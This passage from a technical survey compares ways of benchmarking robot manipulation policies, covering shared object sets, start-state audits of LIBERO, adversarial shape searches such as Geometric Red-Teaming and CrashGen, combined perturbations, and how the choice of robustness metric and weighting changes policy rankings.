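*RoboPRO*, from Li and colleagues, divides its 80 tasks by length. Sixty are atomic tasks that use one skill, such as putting a mouse on a pad. The other twenty are compositional tasks that chain two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking out an item, closing the cabinet and putting the item on a shelf. An object-centric test should begin with atomic tasks, because if a robot drops a deformed jar in the second of four steps, the last two steps provide no information about how it handles the jar.

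### Shared objects and task boards

The YCB set, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, consists of everyday physical objects that laboratories can share, with matching digital models. *A Cross-Embodiment Gripper Benchmark* calls it the most widely adopted object set for testing manipulation. But researchers usually select from it, so "tested on YCB" can mean different objects in each paper. Goel and colleagues used 22 YCB objects, and *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors* used ten. *FIRMGrasp* (2026) used four in its main study and later replaced one can with another so that every object would fit a particular robot hand.

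For insertion, NIST designed a series of assembly task boards, which are panels with standard parts to fit. According to *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), boards 1 to 3 cover small parts and board 4 covers cable harnesses. Board 1 has 20 pairs of parts, including pegs, gears, electrical connectors and threaded nuts. *AlphaNIST* (2026) reports the first policy trained by trial and error across several tasks that can assemble all 20 pairs. *VE2VF* (2026) trained on three tasks with 3D-printed parts and tested on eight tasks on a replica of the board, and *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework, includes only some of the 20. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) describes a larger collection of 100 pairs, which an earlier system called AutoMate prepared for simulation.

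These sets supply only nominal objects, so a protocol would still have to add the perturbations. For insertion, *ContactBench 1.0* mentions an existing tool, MatchMaker, that generates pairs of parts with a chosen clearance. A tester could use it to make a series of progressively tighter fits, starting from a peg on board 1, though no source discussed here combines MatchMaker with that board.

### What a task entry must contain

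*RoboPRO* defines a task formally as

$$\mathcal{T}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{O},P,\rho_0,\ell,g,T).$$

The first three symbols are the possible states, actions and observations. $P$ gives the next state after each action, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of start states, $\ell$ is the instruction, $g$ is the success test and $T$ is the time limit. An object's mass and friction are only implicit in $P$, so an object-centric protocol has to list them separately. The table compares a checklist inferred from this definition with a published task.

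| Part of the entry | What it has to fix | Plug insertion in Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object files | visible mesh, contact mesh, mass, centre of mass, friction, joint properties | meshes cut into convex pieces; no masses or friction values in the paper |
| Start states | the rule for drawing them, and the states drawn | socket shifted by up to 10 cm each way, raised by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5 degrees, with the plug above it |
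| Time limit | number of steps and their length | 256 steps |
| Success test | a program with all its thresholds | plug within 3 mm of the socket's base, plus the doubtful 0.15 m condition |
| Robot | arm, gripper, fingertips, controller | Franka Panda arm that receives small changes in hand position |
| Cameras and other inputs | positions, resolution, any data from the simulator | one policy gets the target position with up to 1 mm of error, the other a 3D scan from several cameras |

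Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, so a friction value for the bottle is incomplete without the fingertip material. The object's entry must also specify the robot, because whether a grasp works depends on the gripper as well as the object. *RoboLab* leaves the choice of robot until the test runs, which makes its tasks easy to reuse, but a jar that one gripper can hold may be too wide for another. Reports of object-centric scores should therefore name the robot along with the policy.

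*RoboDojo* sets time limits at 1.2 times the length that 90% of the demonstrations stay within, or 1.5 times for short tasks with automatically generated demonstrations. If the demonstrations use only the nominal object, however, the limit may be too strict for a deformed one that needs a slower approach. A safer rule would base the limit on the reference solver's time for the hardest admitted shape.

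### Start positions that hardly vary

A written rule for start states is not enough, because the supplied files may not follow it. Each LIBERO task declares a region in which the target should start and comes with 50 fixed start states. *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Allada, Bhatia and colleagues) compared the two. In the Object suite, the declared regions measure 5 by 5 cm, but the supplied positions span only 0.0 to 1.9 cm, depending on the task. In six of the ten tasks, the target always starts at the same point, to the precision of the stored numbers. The ten targets share two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart.

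The audit summarises this with the placement radius, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's start positions $x(s)$:

$$R=\min_c\max_s\lVert x(s)-c\rVert.$$

A robot that always reaches for the centre of that circle misses by at most $R$. In the Object suite, $R$ averages 0.30 cm for the targets and never exceeds 1.17 cm. In the Long suite, it averages 3.10 cm, and the positions fill their declared regions. In the Spatial and Goal suites, the supplied positions spread over 2.9 and 3.0 cm on average, although the declared regions average only 2.0 cm. These two suites count as covering their regions in the audit, but their states also do not match the declaration.

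To test whether the narrow spread matters, Allada and colleagues used a controller without a camera that always reached for the average positions of the soup can and the basket. It succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts from the supplied states, but in only 10 of 30 when the can's position was drawn from the whole declared square. Given the true positions, the same controller succeeded in all 30, so the new states were not too hard.

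The figures are consistent. Seventeen attempts changed from success to failure and two changed from failure to success, which gives the reported p-value of 0.0007. A grasp that tolerates an error of 1.6 cm would cover about a third of a 5 by 5 cm square, which matches 10 successes in 30.

The evidence is still narrow because the experiment covers only one task and one hand-written controller. It does not show that any trained policy uses the shortcut. A trained component that predicted the target's position fell from 19 to 13 successes in 30, which could be chance. The paper is a preprint posted in August 2026, and two of its four authors, Avneh Bhatia and Joshua Selvaraj, work at the company Exea Labs. But the main finding doesn't depend on the experiment, since anyone can check it by comparing the start positions with the task files.

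A fixed start position can also weaken a shape test, because the gripper may meet the object from the same side every time, so a dent on the other side never affects the result. A protocol should publish the start states along with the rule, report $R$ for each object, and use the same start states for the nominal and deformed versions.

### Which objects count for which policy

A robustness test may not be meaningful if the policy rarely succeeds on the nominal object, even when objects and start states are identical. Goel and colleagues report drops relative to success on the nominal object, so if a policy grasps an object in 2 of 64 attempts, losing one success counts as a 50% drop. They therefore tested the grasping policy Contact-GraspNet only on the 22 YCB objects that it could grasp in at least 25% of 64 nominal attempts. For these objects, a 50% drop means losing at least eight successes.

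*RoboDojo* had no such rule, and its results table lists a drop of minus 100% for OpenVLA-OFT because the policy's score rose from 0.03 out of 100 in the standard scenes to 0.06 in the randomised ones. The best policy averaged 8.80% success, against 76.03% for human experts, and no policy exceeded 15% in any dimension. A 25% rule would probably exclude most of the benchmark's tasks for every policy.

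The threshold works well for studying one policy, as Goel and colleagues did. If each policy in a comparison has to pass the threshold separately, each gets its own set of objects, and the weaker policy may get the easier set. Suppose policy A can grasp only four cans and keeps 90% of its success when they are deformed. Policy B can grasp the same cans and six awkward tools, and keeps 95% on the cans and 60% on the tools. Averaged over the objects that each can grasp, A scores 90% and B scores 74%, although B is better on every object.

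Using only the objects that both policies can grasp corrects the order, with B ahead by 95% to 90%. But this excludes the tools, which were the most informative objects for B. The shared set also shrinks as more policies are added, and one very weak policy could empty it. Results for earlier policies would then change without anyone rerunning them.

Fixing a common set of objects before testing any policy avoids this. The reference solver determines which objects are possible, and every policy attempts all of them in both nominal and deformed versions. If policies A and B both succeed on 80% of attempts with each nominal object they can grasp, and A never succeeds with the tools, their success rates over the deformed set are 28.8% and 59.2%. These rates reflect both basic skill and robustness, so they must be reported alongside the nominal rates. Relative drops can be a secondary result for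 each pair of policies, calculated on the objects where both pass the threshold and published with a list of those objects.

Testers also need to measure the nominal rate again after selecting the objects. With 64 attempts, an object whose true success rate is 25% passes the threshold about half the time, in the runs where the policy does well by chance. If the nominal rate is taken from those same runs, measured success will tend to fall on the next test even when the object has not changed.

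## Choosing the test cases: fixed lists, random samples and search

Deforming a bottle by moving four handle points takes 12 numbers, three for each point. If each number can be anything from −3 to 3 mm in half-millimetre steps, there are about 23 trillion possible shapes, and a tester can try perhaps a few hundred. A protocol therefore needs a rule for choosing cases, and what the score means depends on that rule.

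### What each rule measures

A fixed list gives every policy the same published cases, such as the 335 evaluation cases of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Anyone can repeat the test, but the score covers only those cases, so it misses weaknesses that the list's designers did not anticipate.

A random sample estimates the average success rate over a stated distribution. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as this kind of average over an "uncertainty set" of changed instructions, observations, actions and environments. The average also depends on how likely each case in the set is to be drawn. If one tester draws handle widths evenly between 20 and 40 mm and another draws them mostly near 30 mm, they will report different scores even though both stay within the same set. A protocol therefore has to publish the sampling weights as well as the limits.

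A search uses the results of earlier cases to choose later ones, with the aim of finding the lowest success rate in the admissible set. It can find a shape on which the policy fails, but it can't rule out a worse one. Measurement noise aside, the true lowest success rate is at or below the lowest rate the search finds.

Random samples often miss rare failures. If a share $q$ of the admissible shapes defeats a policy, the chance that $n$ random shapes include at least one of them is

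$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1% and 100 shapes, the chance is 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 300 shapes.

A tester can also draw a random sample once, publish it and reuse it as a fixed list. Every policy is then tested on the same shapes, and the average still estimates performance over the distribution. This looks like the best available rule for ranking policies, although that is an inference and not a recommendation from the sources.

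### The search in Geometric Red-Teaming

Goel and colleagues search by trial and error, because the simulator returns a success rate but no gradient to show which way to move the handle points. For each object the program does the following:

1. It draws ten sets of handle displacements from a normal distribution.
2. In each set it picks half of the handle points at random and adds a further random displacement to them.
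3. It deforms the mesh with each set.
4. It runs the frozen policy, whose weights do not change, on each shape in parallel simulations with random start positions. Each shape gets 64 grasps, 128 insertions or 4,096 drawer openings.
5. It ranks the shapes by the policy's performance, keeps the most damaging ones and copies them until there are ten again.
6. It returns to step 2. After ten rounds it reports the shape with the lowest performance from any round.

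Moving only half of the points helps preserve what the search has already found. If a bottle is hard to grasp because two points have moved inwards together, shifting every point would probably undo the effect. The idea comes from TOPDM, an earlier method for planning the movements of dexterous robot hands.

The program has to save the worst shape found in any round, because every copy gets new random displacements before its next test and may be easier than its parent. Goel and colleagues observe that success often rises and falls during a search instead of declining steadily.

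One search tests 100 shapes, which requires 6,400 simulated attempts per object for grasping. The search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card, depending on the policy and its inputs.

According to the main text, the best shapes change the distribution from which the program draws new displacements, but in the printed algorithm the program copies the best shapes and always draws from the initial distribution. Another laboratory could not repeat the search exactly without knowing which version was used.

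The reported step size is also doubtful. Goel and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.001 on a mesh scaled to a unit cube, which is 0.2 mm on a 20 cm screwdriver. With steps that small, a handle point would typically drift by less than a millimetre over the whole search. But they also report that larger steps often made surfaces pass through themselves, which is hard to imagine with steps of a fraction of a millimetre. If 0.001 is instead the variance, the standard deviation is about 6 mm on the same screwdriver, which is more consistent with the self-intersections.

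### How much of the damage random changes already find

Goel and colleagues ran five versions of the method on the 22 YCB objects, using the grasping policy Contact-GraspNet, to find out what each part of the method contributes. The drop is again measured on the worst shape found.

| Handle points | How displacements change | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | at random | 63.3% |
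| Chosen by the language model | at random | 65.1% |
| Random choice from the candidates | by search | 68.4% |
| All candidates | by search | 71.4% |
| Chosen by the language model | by search | 76.3% |

Choosing the worst random shapes, the simplest version of the method, produces 83% of the drop in success rate that the full search does. A policy that grasps the ordinary objects 80% of the time would succeed in about 29% of attempts on the worst random shapes and 19% on the worst shapes found by search.

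The search and the choice of handle points work better together. The language model's handle points add 1.8 percentage points to the drop with random displacements and 7.9 with a search. The table lists no margins of error, so the 1.8-point increase may be noise.

All five rows report the worst shape that the program tried, so the 63% drop in success in the first row is for the most damaging of many random shapes, not a typical one. Picking the lowest of many noisy results also exaggerates the drop in all five rows.

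The speed figures are harder to interpret. The policy's success took an average of 7.3 rounds to fall by half with the full method and 10.00 with random displacements, but the search lasts only ten rounds. A value of ten apparently also covers cases where success never fell by half, because the drawer search under a deformation budget has the same value with an average drop of only 44.7%. An average of 10.00 would mean that no object's success fell by half before the last round, which is surprising given that random displacements ended with an average drop of 63%.

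For a protocol, the first row matters more than the last because a hundred random shapes, drawn once, can be used to test every policy, whereas a search has to be rerun for each one. Random draws would presumably do worse on tasks where few shapes make the policy fail. Insertion may be such a task, but the ablation covers only grasping with one policy.

### CrashGen: learning where the failures are

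A search that takes hours per object is slow for a test with hundreds of objects. The master's thesis *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) presents a faster way to produce damaging shapes. It trains CrashGen, a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into an output in small steps), on handle displacements that Geometric Red-Teaming had already found. CrashGen takes a cloud of points on a new object's surface and generates displacements in seconds. The same deformation method as before then applies them to the mesh.

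In simulation, CrashGen produced variants that caused failures for over 80% of objects it had not seen in training. The significance of this result depends on how many variants it may try per object and how large a drop in performance counts as a failure. Because random displacements do well on grasping, the most informative comparison would be with an equal number of random variants.

CrashGen is trained on shapes that caused particular policies to fail, so it will tend to generate similar shapes. A new policy may fail on shapes unlike those in the training examples. CrashGen is therefore better suited to producing many candidates with little compute than to estimating a worst case, and each candidate still has to be tested in simulation to confirm that it causes a failure. A standard that used CrashGen, or any other learned shape model, would have to publish the generated meshes.

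### Searches over scenes, words and images

Other failure searches mostly keep the object's shape fixed. According to Goel and colleagues, RoboMD uses reinforcement learning to train a second program that changes attributes of the scene during a rollout and is rewarded when the policy fails. Someone has to list the attributes in advance, which is easy for the colour of a table and hard for the curve of a handle. Embodied Red Teaming (2024) varies the instruction. The subtitle of Predictive Red Teaming (2025), "Breaking policies without breaking robots", suggests that it aims to predict failures without causing them on a physical robot.

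Two papers extend the idea to newer policies. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks world-action models, policies that predict both how the scene will develop and what the robot should do. It searches for the change to the camera image that shifts the predicted actions most, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel value can change. The search itself needs only the policy's output, not the full rollout that Geometric Red-Teaming requires for every trial. *RedVLA* (2026) applies physical red teaming to VLAs.

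A large shift in the predicted actions is an imperfect proxy for failure, because a robot can pick up a mug in several ways. Guo and colleagues tested a related proxy, their network's error on recorded actions, and found a correlation of −0.95 with the success rate, but that result is for noise added to the robot's actions. A deformed plug often causes failure only when it touches the socket and turns in the gripper, so the actions predicted before contact may not reveal the problem. A shape search could use a measure that is quick to compute to discard harmless candidates, but it would still need rollouts for the rest.

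Guo and colleagues also show that a search can work on a short list. They treat 17 kinds of perturbation as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The standard rule for such problems picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat h_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is the average harm measured so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried option $i$, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ sets how much the rule favours options with few tries. The program thus spends most of its effort on harmful perturbations without dropping the others too early. Guo and colleagues use a rule of this type to choose training data. A tester could use it to find a policy's weakest point among, say, eight object properties, although the properties would then receive unequal numbers of trials.

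*FATE-VLA* (2026) argues that existing tests rely on predefined perturbations or an adversarial objective, and it aims to generate scenes that reveal many different kinds of failure. Variety also matters for Geometric Red-Teaming. Because the program keeps copying its most damaging shapes, ten bottles in the last round may all derive from one earlier shape and share the same dent. One of these bottles is enough to report the worst result found, but a list of test cases built from all ten would test the same weakness ten times.

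### Why searched scores are hard to compare

A search that adapts to each policy tests each policy on different test cases. Suppose policy A keeps 40% of its success on the worst bottle found for it, and policy B keeps 30% on the worst bottle found for it. B might still do better than A on both bottles.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* takes its test cases from a fixed list, but it includes a real example involving two of its object changes. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites.

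| Policy | Rim, opening or receiving part reshaped | Target moved and turned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 86.3% | 36.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 21.7% | 60.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT leads LingBot-VA by 65 points on the reshaped parts but trails it by 24 on the moved targets, so a tester who looked for one policy's failures would choose cases that favor the other.

A deformed shape that makes one policy fail may or may not make another fail. Goel and colleagues do not test one policy's CrashShapes on another, but they found that the handle points that most reduced performance differed between the two insertion policies. They suggest that the policy that receives positions relies on mechanical contact, while the one that receives a 3D scan relies on visible shape. If so, the two policies have at least partly different weaknesses. *BadWAM* includes transfer between policies among its research questions,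 and shape tests need the same experiment.

### Equal budgets, pooled failures and cross-testing

Every search needs the same budget, because a longer search can only lower the worst result found. Testers should count the budget in shapes and rollouts, since a faster graphics card gets through more of both in four hours. They should also keep the handle points fixed and repeat the search with several random seeds.

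Results obtained with equal budgets may still not be comparable. Suppose 1% of admissible shapes make policy A fail every time and 5% do the same to policy B. Both have a worst-case score of zero. With 100 random shapes, a tester has a 63% chance of finding a failure for A and a 99.4% chance for B, so A may look robust through luck. The settings of a guided search may also work better against one policy than another. For example, Goel and colleagues' step size might be effective against a grasp planner but not against a VLA, and the VLA would then score well because the search missed its failures.

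Another remedy is to search against several policies, pool the shapes that cause failures, remove near-duplicates and unsolved cases, and test every policy on the resulting fixed list. The mix of cases on that list can still decide the ranking. OpenVLA-OFT leads LingBot-VA by 61% to 41% when the list has equal numbers of cases from the two columns above, but trails it by 49% to 51% when there are three moved targets for every reshaped part.

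Pooling failures from several policies also puts those policies at a disadvantage. Suppose three policies supply 20 shapes each, and each policy succeeds on 20% of attempts with its own shapes and 60% with the other 40. Each then scores about 47% overall. A new policy of the same general ability would score 60%, because none of the shapes were chosen for its failures.

The cleanest way to reduce bias in the ranking is to search for test cases against source policies that are not ranked. Some bias remains, since a new policy may share weaknesses with a source policy built on the same base network. The source policies should therefore differ in architecture and inputs, and the test list should name them. The difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus likewise depend on the policies used to set them.

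The most informative remedy is to test every policy on the shapes found against each policy and put the results in a table. Let $M_{ij}$ be the success rate of policy $i$ on the shapes found against policy $j$. The diagonal entries $M_{ii}$ are each policy's own worst results. Low values throughout column $j$ mean that the shapes defeat most policies, whereas a low value only at $M_{jj}$ means that the weakness is specific to policy $j$. To compare two policies fairly, a tester can leave out both of their columns and average each policy's success rates over the rest, so that neither is tested on shapes selected against it.

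Most of the computation for such a table goes into the searches. With 17 policies and 22 objects, a grasping test would need 374 searches, or about 2.4 million simulated grasps. Testing each policy's worst shape for each object on the other 16 policies would add about 383,000 grasps, or 16%. At the speeds that Goel and colleagues report, the searches would take between 187 and roughly 1,500 hours on one graphics card. An organisation that runs a benchmark could manage this, but it would be a heavy burden for every research group that wants to add a policy.

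These remedies are inferences from how the searches work, and no experiment with deformed shapes supports them yet. Until someone fills in a cross-testing table, a standard would do better to rank policies on a published random sample. It could separately list the worst shape found for each policy and the number of shapes and rollouts used to find it.

### Several changes at once

A real bottle may be wider, heavier and more slippery than the one in training, all at once. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of shifts in each, from 861 pairs to 11,480 triples for the 42 shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which tests ten of each on five policies.

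They compare each combination with the more damaging of its parts. A lower result does not by itself prove that the changes interact, as they point out, because two independent causes of failure already do more harm than one. A better comparison estimates what independent causes would produce. If a policy succeeds at a rate $p_0$ on the nominal task and at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ under two single changes, the expected rate under both is roughly

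$$p_{AB}\approx\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_0}.$$

It is only rough because the rates are averages over tasks that differ. The table applies it to π0.5.

| Changes combined | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Target resized; new table texture | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| Clearance and pose of an opening changed; new object colour | 69.4% | 12.5% |
| Carried object dropped; instruction reworded | 65.9% | 17.5% |
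| Receiver blocked; arm knocked out of position | 16.6% | 73.8% |

The second row is one of three combinations on which all five policies score between 9.2% and 12.9%, compared with 69.6% to 99.2% on the single changes. All three combinations include the changed opening. One adds a new object colour, another adds arm and gripper commands that arrive out of step, and the third adds both the out-of-step commands and a new table texture. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents these results as evidence that robustness to single shifts can collapse when several occur together.

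The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that reading. All five policies did far better with both changes (60% to 81%) than with the blocked receiver alone (15% to 21%), although a second disturbance should not make a task easier. Their rates with both changes were close to those with only the arm displaced, as if the blocking object had not been in the way. Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT scored 38.3% when only the camera moved, but 81.3% when the researchers also added similar-looking objects and a new table texture. The changes evidently did not have the same effect in combination as in the single tests, perhaps because their settings or triggers differed.

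The collapsed scores also lie suspiciously close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight evaluation tasks. The published percentages fit 240 rollouts per combination, or 30 per task. A policy that always completed one task and never the other seven would score 12.5%, which is exactly the result for OpenVLA-OFT on all three combinations. (The highest score, 12.9%, corresponds to 31 successes, so at least one must have come from a second task.)

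No policy exceeds 87.1% on any combination, just under seven in eight. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, scores 86.7% when object colour, table texture and lighting all change, although its results when each changes alone predict about 98%. One task may therefore fail in nearly every combination, and only one may succeed in the three combinations where scores collapse. Per-task results would settle this, but the tables give only averages.

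The paper describes a human review of the cases with single shifts, but no check that the combined tasks were solvable. A real interaction between shifts is possible in the two combinations with the timing fault, since a gripper that opens late could matter more above a tight opening. An interaction is much less likely in the combination that adds only a new colour, because Cosmos Policy scored 99.2% with the new colours alone and colour does not affect whether an object fits.

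Faulty or altered scenes are therefore a more likely explanation than a weakness shared by all five policies, but this is not proven. The experiment did not include LingBot-VA, which solved a blocked task that the other 16 policies failed. Under the labels proposed earlier for the reference solver, these cases are unresolved and should not count towards a score.

A combination of changes can make a task impossible even when each change alone does not. For example, suppose a gripper that can press with 30 N has to hold a 1 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.5. By the earlier grip force formula, each finger needs 9.8 N. Doubling the mass or halving the friction raises this to 19.6 N, but doing both raises it to 39.2 N, which is more than the gripper can supply. The reference solver therefore has to complete every combination that a protocol admits, not only the single changes.

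A protocol could limit the number of combinations by using pairwise testing, a method from software testing. Eight object properties with three levels each have 6,561 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen cases can cover every pair of levels from different properties at least once. If a case failed, testers would have to remove its changes one at a time to find which pair caused the failure.

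## Turning success rates into a robustness score

Testing a policy produces one success rate for the nominal task and at least one for each perturbation, which is often tested at several strengths. *LIBERO-MOR* gives 67 success rates per policy, one nominal and 66 perturbed. Benchmarks summarize these rates in different ways, and the choice of method can change which policy ranks first.

### The measures

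Let $S_0$ be a policy's nominal success rate and $S_P$ its average success rate under perturbation. The drop in percentage points and the relative robustness are

$$\Delta=S_0-S_P,\qquad \mathrm{RR}=\frac{S_P}{S_0}.$$

A policy whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% has a drop ($\Delta$) of 20 points and a relative robustness ($\mathrm{RR}$) of 75%. Since $\Delta=S_0(1-\mathrm{RR})$, where $S_0$ is the nominal success rate, a policy with a low nominal rate cannot have a large drop.

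Goel and colleagues search for the most damaging shape of each object and report a worst-case relative drop. If object $o$ has nominal success $S_{0,o}$, and $m_o$ is the lowest success rate that the search found, the average over $n$ objects is

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\frac{S_{0,o}-m_o}{S_{0,o}}.$$

$W$ is an average of ratios, whereas Chen and colleagues divide one overall average by another. Suppose a policy's success falls from 90% to 45% with a bottle and from 30% to 0% with a plug. The relative drops are 50% and 100%, so $W$ is 75%. Average success falls from 60% to 22.5%, so dividing the averages gives a relative drop of 62.5%. $W$ gives the plug and the bottle equal weight, although the policy rarely inserted the plug to begin with. A protocol has to state which calculation it uses.

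Goel and colleagues also plot the relative drop against the number of search rounds and report the area under that curve. The area is large when the search finds severe failures early, so it depends on the search program as well as the policy. To compare policies, it makes more sense to put severity on the horizontal axis, though this is an inference and not their proposal. With $K$ equally spaced severity levels, and $R_k$ as the relative robustness at level $k$, the area under the degradation curve is

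$$A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_{k-1}+R_k}{2},\qquad R_0=1.$$

A policy that loses nothing at any level has an area of 100%.

| Measure | What it tells a user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success under perturbation | how often the robot will finish the job in changed conditions | mixes basic skill with robustness |
| Drop in points | how many extra failures to expect per 100 attempts | small for policies that already fail often |
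| Relative robustness | what share of its normal success the policy keeps | rises if nominal success gets worse |
| Worst-case relative drop | how much harm the most damaging shape found can do | depends on how long and how well the tester searched |
| Area under the degradation curve | how much success survives as the change grows | depends on the spacing of the levels |

A policy that always fails has a drop of zero, which is the best possible value. Its relative robustness is zero divided by zero, so Chen and colleagues define the ratio only for policies with some clean success. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a milder, real case. Of its 17 policies, π0 has the smallest drop under static shifts, 25.1 points, but also the second-lowest success rate under those shifts, 38.6%. Its nominal rate was only 63.8%, which left less room for a drop. MolmoAct2 drops slightly more, by 26.0 points, but still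 succeeds in 71.2% of rollouts under the same shifts.

Relative robustness can rise when a policy gets worse. If an update lowers nominal success from 90% to 80% and leaves perturbed success at 54%, the ratio of perturbed to nominal success rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The ratio also lets new successes offset lost ones. Suppose a policy succeeds from 80 of 100 start states with the nominal object and from 60 with a deformed one, giving a relative robustness of 75%. If only 50 of those 60 states were ones where it had also succeeded with the nominal object, it kept 62.5% of its original successes and gained ten new ones. Chen and colleagues pair each perturbed rollout with a clean one from the same state, so their data would allow someone to calculate the percentage kept. For policies that act partly at random, one clean rollout per state is weak evidence of what the policy can normally do, so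 this calculation would need repeated runs.

### Where the measures disagree

The results for the seven policies in *LIBERO-MOR* show that these differences matter. The last column gives scores recalculated from the published results, with equal weight for each of the five domains (vision, language, proprioception, action and environment).

| Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points | Relative robustness | With equal weight per domain |
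|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 34.32 | 64.62% | 68.4% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 36.00 | 62.30% | 63.2% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 35.67 | 62.06% | 63.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | 37.62 | 60.40% | 61.8% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 45.33 | 52.29% | 53.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 43.86 | 52.58% | 54.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 39.32 | 50.23% | 56.0% |

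UniVLA's success rate drops 4.54 points less than OpenVLA-OFT's under perturbation, so it is more robust by absolute drop. But OpenVLA-OFT keeps a larger share of its clean success rate. It also completes more perturbed tasks, which makes it the better choice for a robot that will work in changing conditions.

The drop and the ratio also rank OpenVLA-OFT above AVA-VLA, even though AVA-VLA succeeds slightly more often under perturbation. AVA-VLA has the larger drop and the slightly lower ratio because its success rate started higher. π0.5 leads on every measure in the table, so the choice of measure does not affect which policy ranks first.

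### Policies that change places

Success on clean tasks is a poor guide to how policies rank under perturbation. AVA-VLA leads CogACT by one point on the clean tasks but trails it by 8.66 points on the perturbed ones. The clean lead is two rollouts out of 200, which is close to a tie, so the perturbed result is a large difference that the clean tasks did not show, more than a reversal. AVA-VLA and GR00T N1.7 have identical clean success rates but differ by 7.71 points on the perturbed tasks.

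The results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* include a clearer reversal. FastWAM, a world-action model, has a higher success rate than π0.5 on nominal tasks (97.8% against 93.3%) but a lower one under runtime shifts (70.1% against 73.8%) and static shifts (55.9% against 66.7%). The table lists eight of the 17 policies in order of nominal success. The fourth column is again a recalculation that weights the benchmark's six categories equally.

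| Policy | Nominal | Static shifts | Static, equal weight per category | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |
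| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 35.3% |

The top five policies are within 1.4 points of each other on the nominal tasks but span 15.3 points under static shifts and 17.2 under runtime shifts. Nominal success separates weak policies from strong ones, since π0 is far behind in every condition, but it isn't useful for comparing the strong policies with each other.

FastWAM trails π0.5 on the static tests mainly because of two categories. On the three observation shifts, FastWAM scores 5.2% and π0.5 scores 43.3%. On the eight condition shifts, which include resized objects and moved plates, FastWAM scores 43.8% and π0.5 scores 60.7%. FastWAM is slightly ahead on the environment and robot-state shifts. A factory with fixed, well-protected cameras could discount the observation results, but the condition results would still favour π0.5 if the factory's objects vary in size or position.

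### How weights decide the order

Every average has weights, even if nobody chose them. In *LIBERO-MOR*, vision accounts for 45% of the overall score. UniVLA has the lowest relative robustness of the seven policies on vision, at 39.5%, but it beats OpenVLA-OFT on language, proprioception and environment. If each domain counts equally, UniVLA moves from last place to fifth, with its overall relative robustness rising from 50.2% to 56.0%. CogACT also moves past TBD-VLA.

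The weight at which two policies swap places is easy to calculate. OpenVLA-OFT's relative robustness is 12.0 points above UniVLA's for vision and 5.1 points below it on average for the other four domains. If vision has weight $w$ and the other domains share the rest equally, the two policies tie when

$$12.0\,w=5.1\,(1-w),$$

which gives $w\approx0.30$. UniVLA leads if vision counts for less than 30% of the score and trails if it counts for more.

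CogACT does better than GR00T N1.7 in all five domains, so no weighting of the domains can put GR00T ahead. In this case, the ranking by success under perturbation is also less sensitive to the weights than the ranking by ratio. Weighting the domains equally doesn't change the order of the seven policies by perturbed success, because UniVLA's low clean success rate still keeps its perturbed success low.

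Weighting categories equally is not automatically fairer than weighting perturbations equally. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the execution category contains only one of the 22 static shifts. Fifteen of the 17 policies score 5% or less on it, while LingBot-VA scores 86.7% and X-VLA 71.7%. With equal category weights, this shift makes up a sixth of the static score. MolmoAct2, which scores zero on it, loses first place to LingBot-VA, and X-VLA passes π0.5.

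Weights should come from the conditions in which people will use the robot, as Chen and colleagues suggest with the example of a deployment with frequent communication delays. A general standard isn't written for a single deployment, but it could still fix its weights before anyone tests a policy, publish the score for each object property, and list the pairs of policies whose order changes under equal weights. Readers would then know which parts of a ranking depend on the weights. These steps are inferred from the two recalculations above.

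### Severity curves

An average over perturbation strengths can hide large differences in how success changes with strength. TBD-VLA averages 36.0% success when the benchmark withholds readings of the robot's joints and hand, and 38.8% when the instruction is ambiguous. At the mild, medium and strong settings, however, its success rates are 68.0%, 39.5% and 0.5% with missing readings, and 38.0%, 40.0% and 38.5% with ambiguous instructions. An engineer could tolerate an occasional lost reading, but even the mildest ambiguity reduces success about as much as the strongest.

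Motion blur separates two of the strongest policies in the same way. π0.5 keeps 67.0% of its clean success under mild blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA stays near 68% throughout. With equally spaced levels, the area under the curve is about 51% for π0.5 and 74% for TBD-VLA. The areas correctly rank TBD-VLA higher, but they don't show that π0.5 almost always fails under strong blur, which is the fact most relevant to safety.

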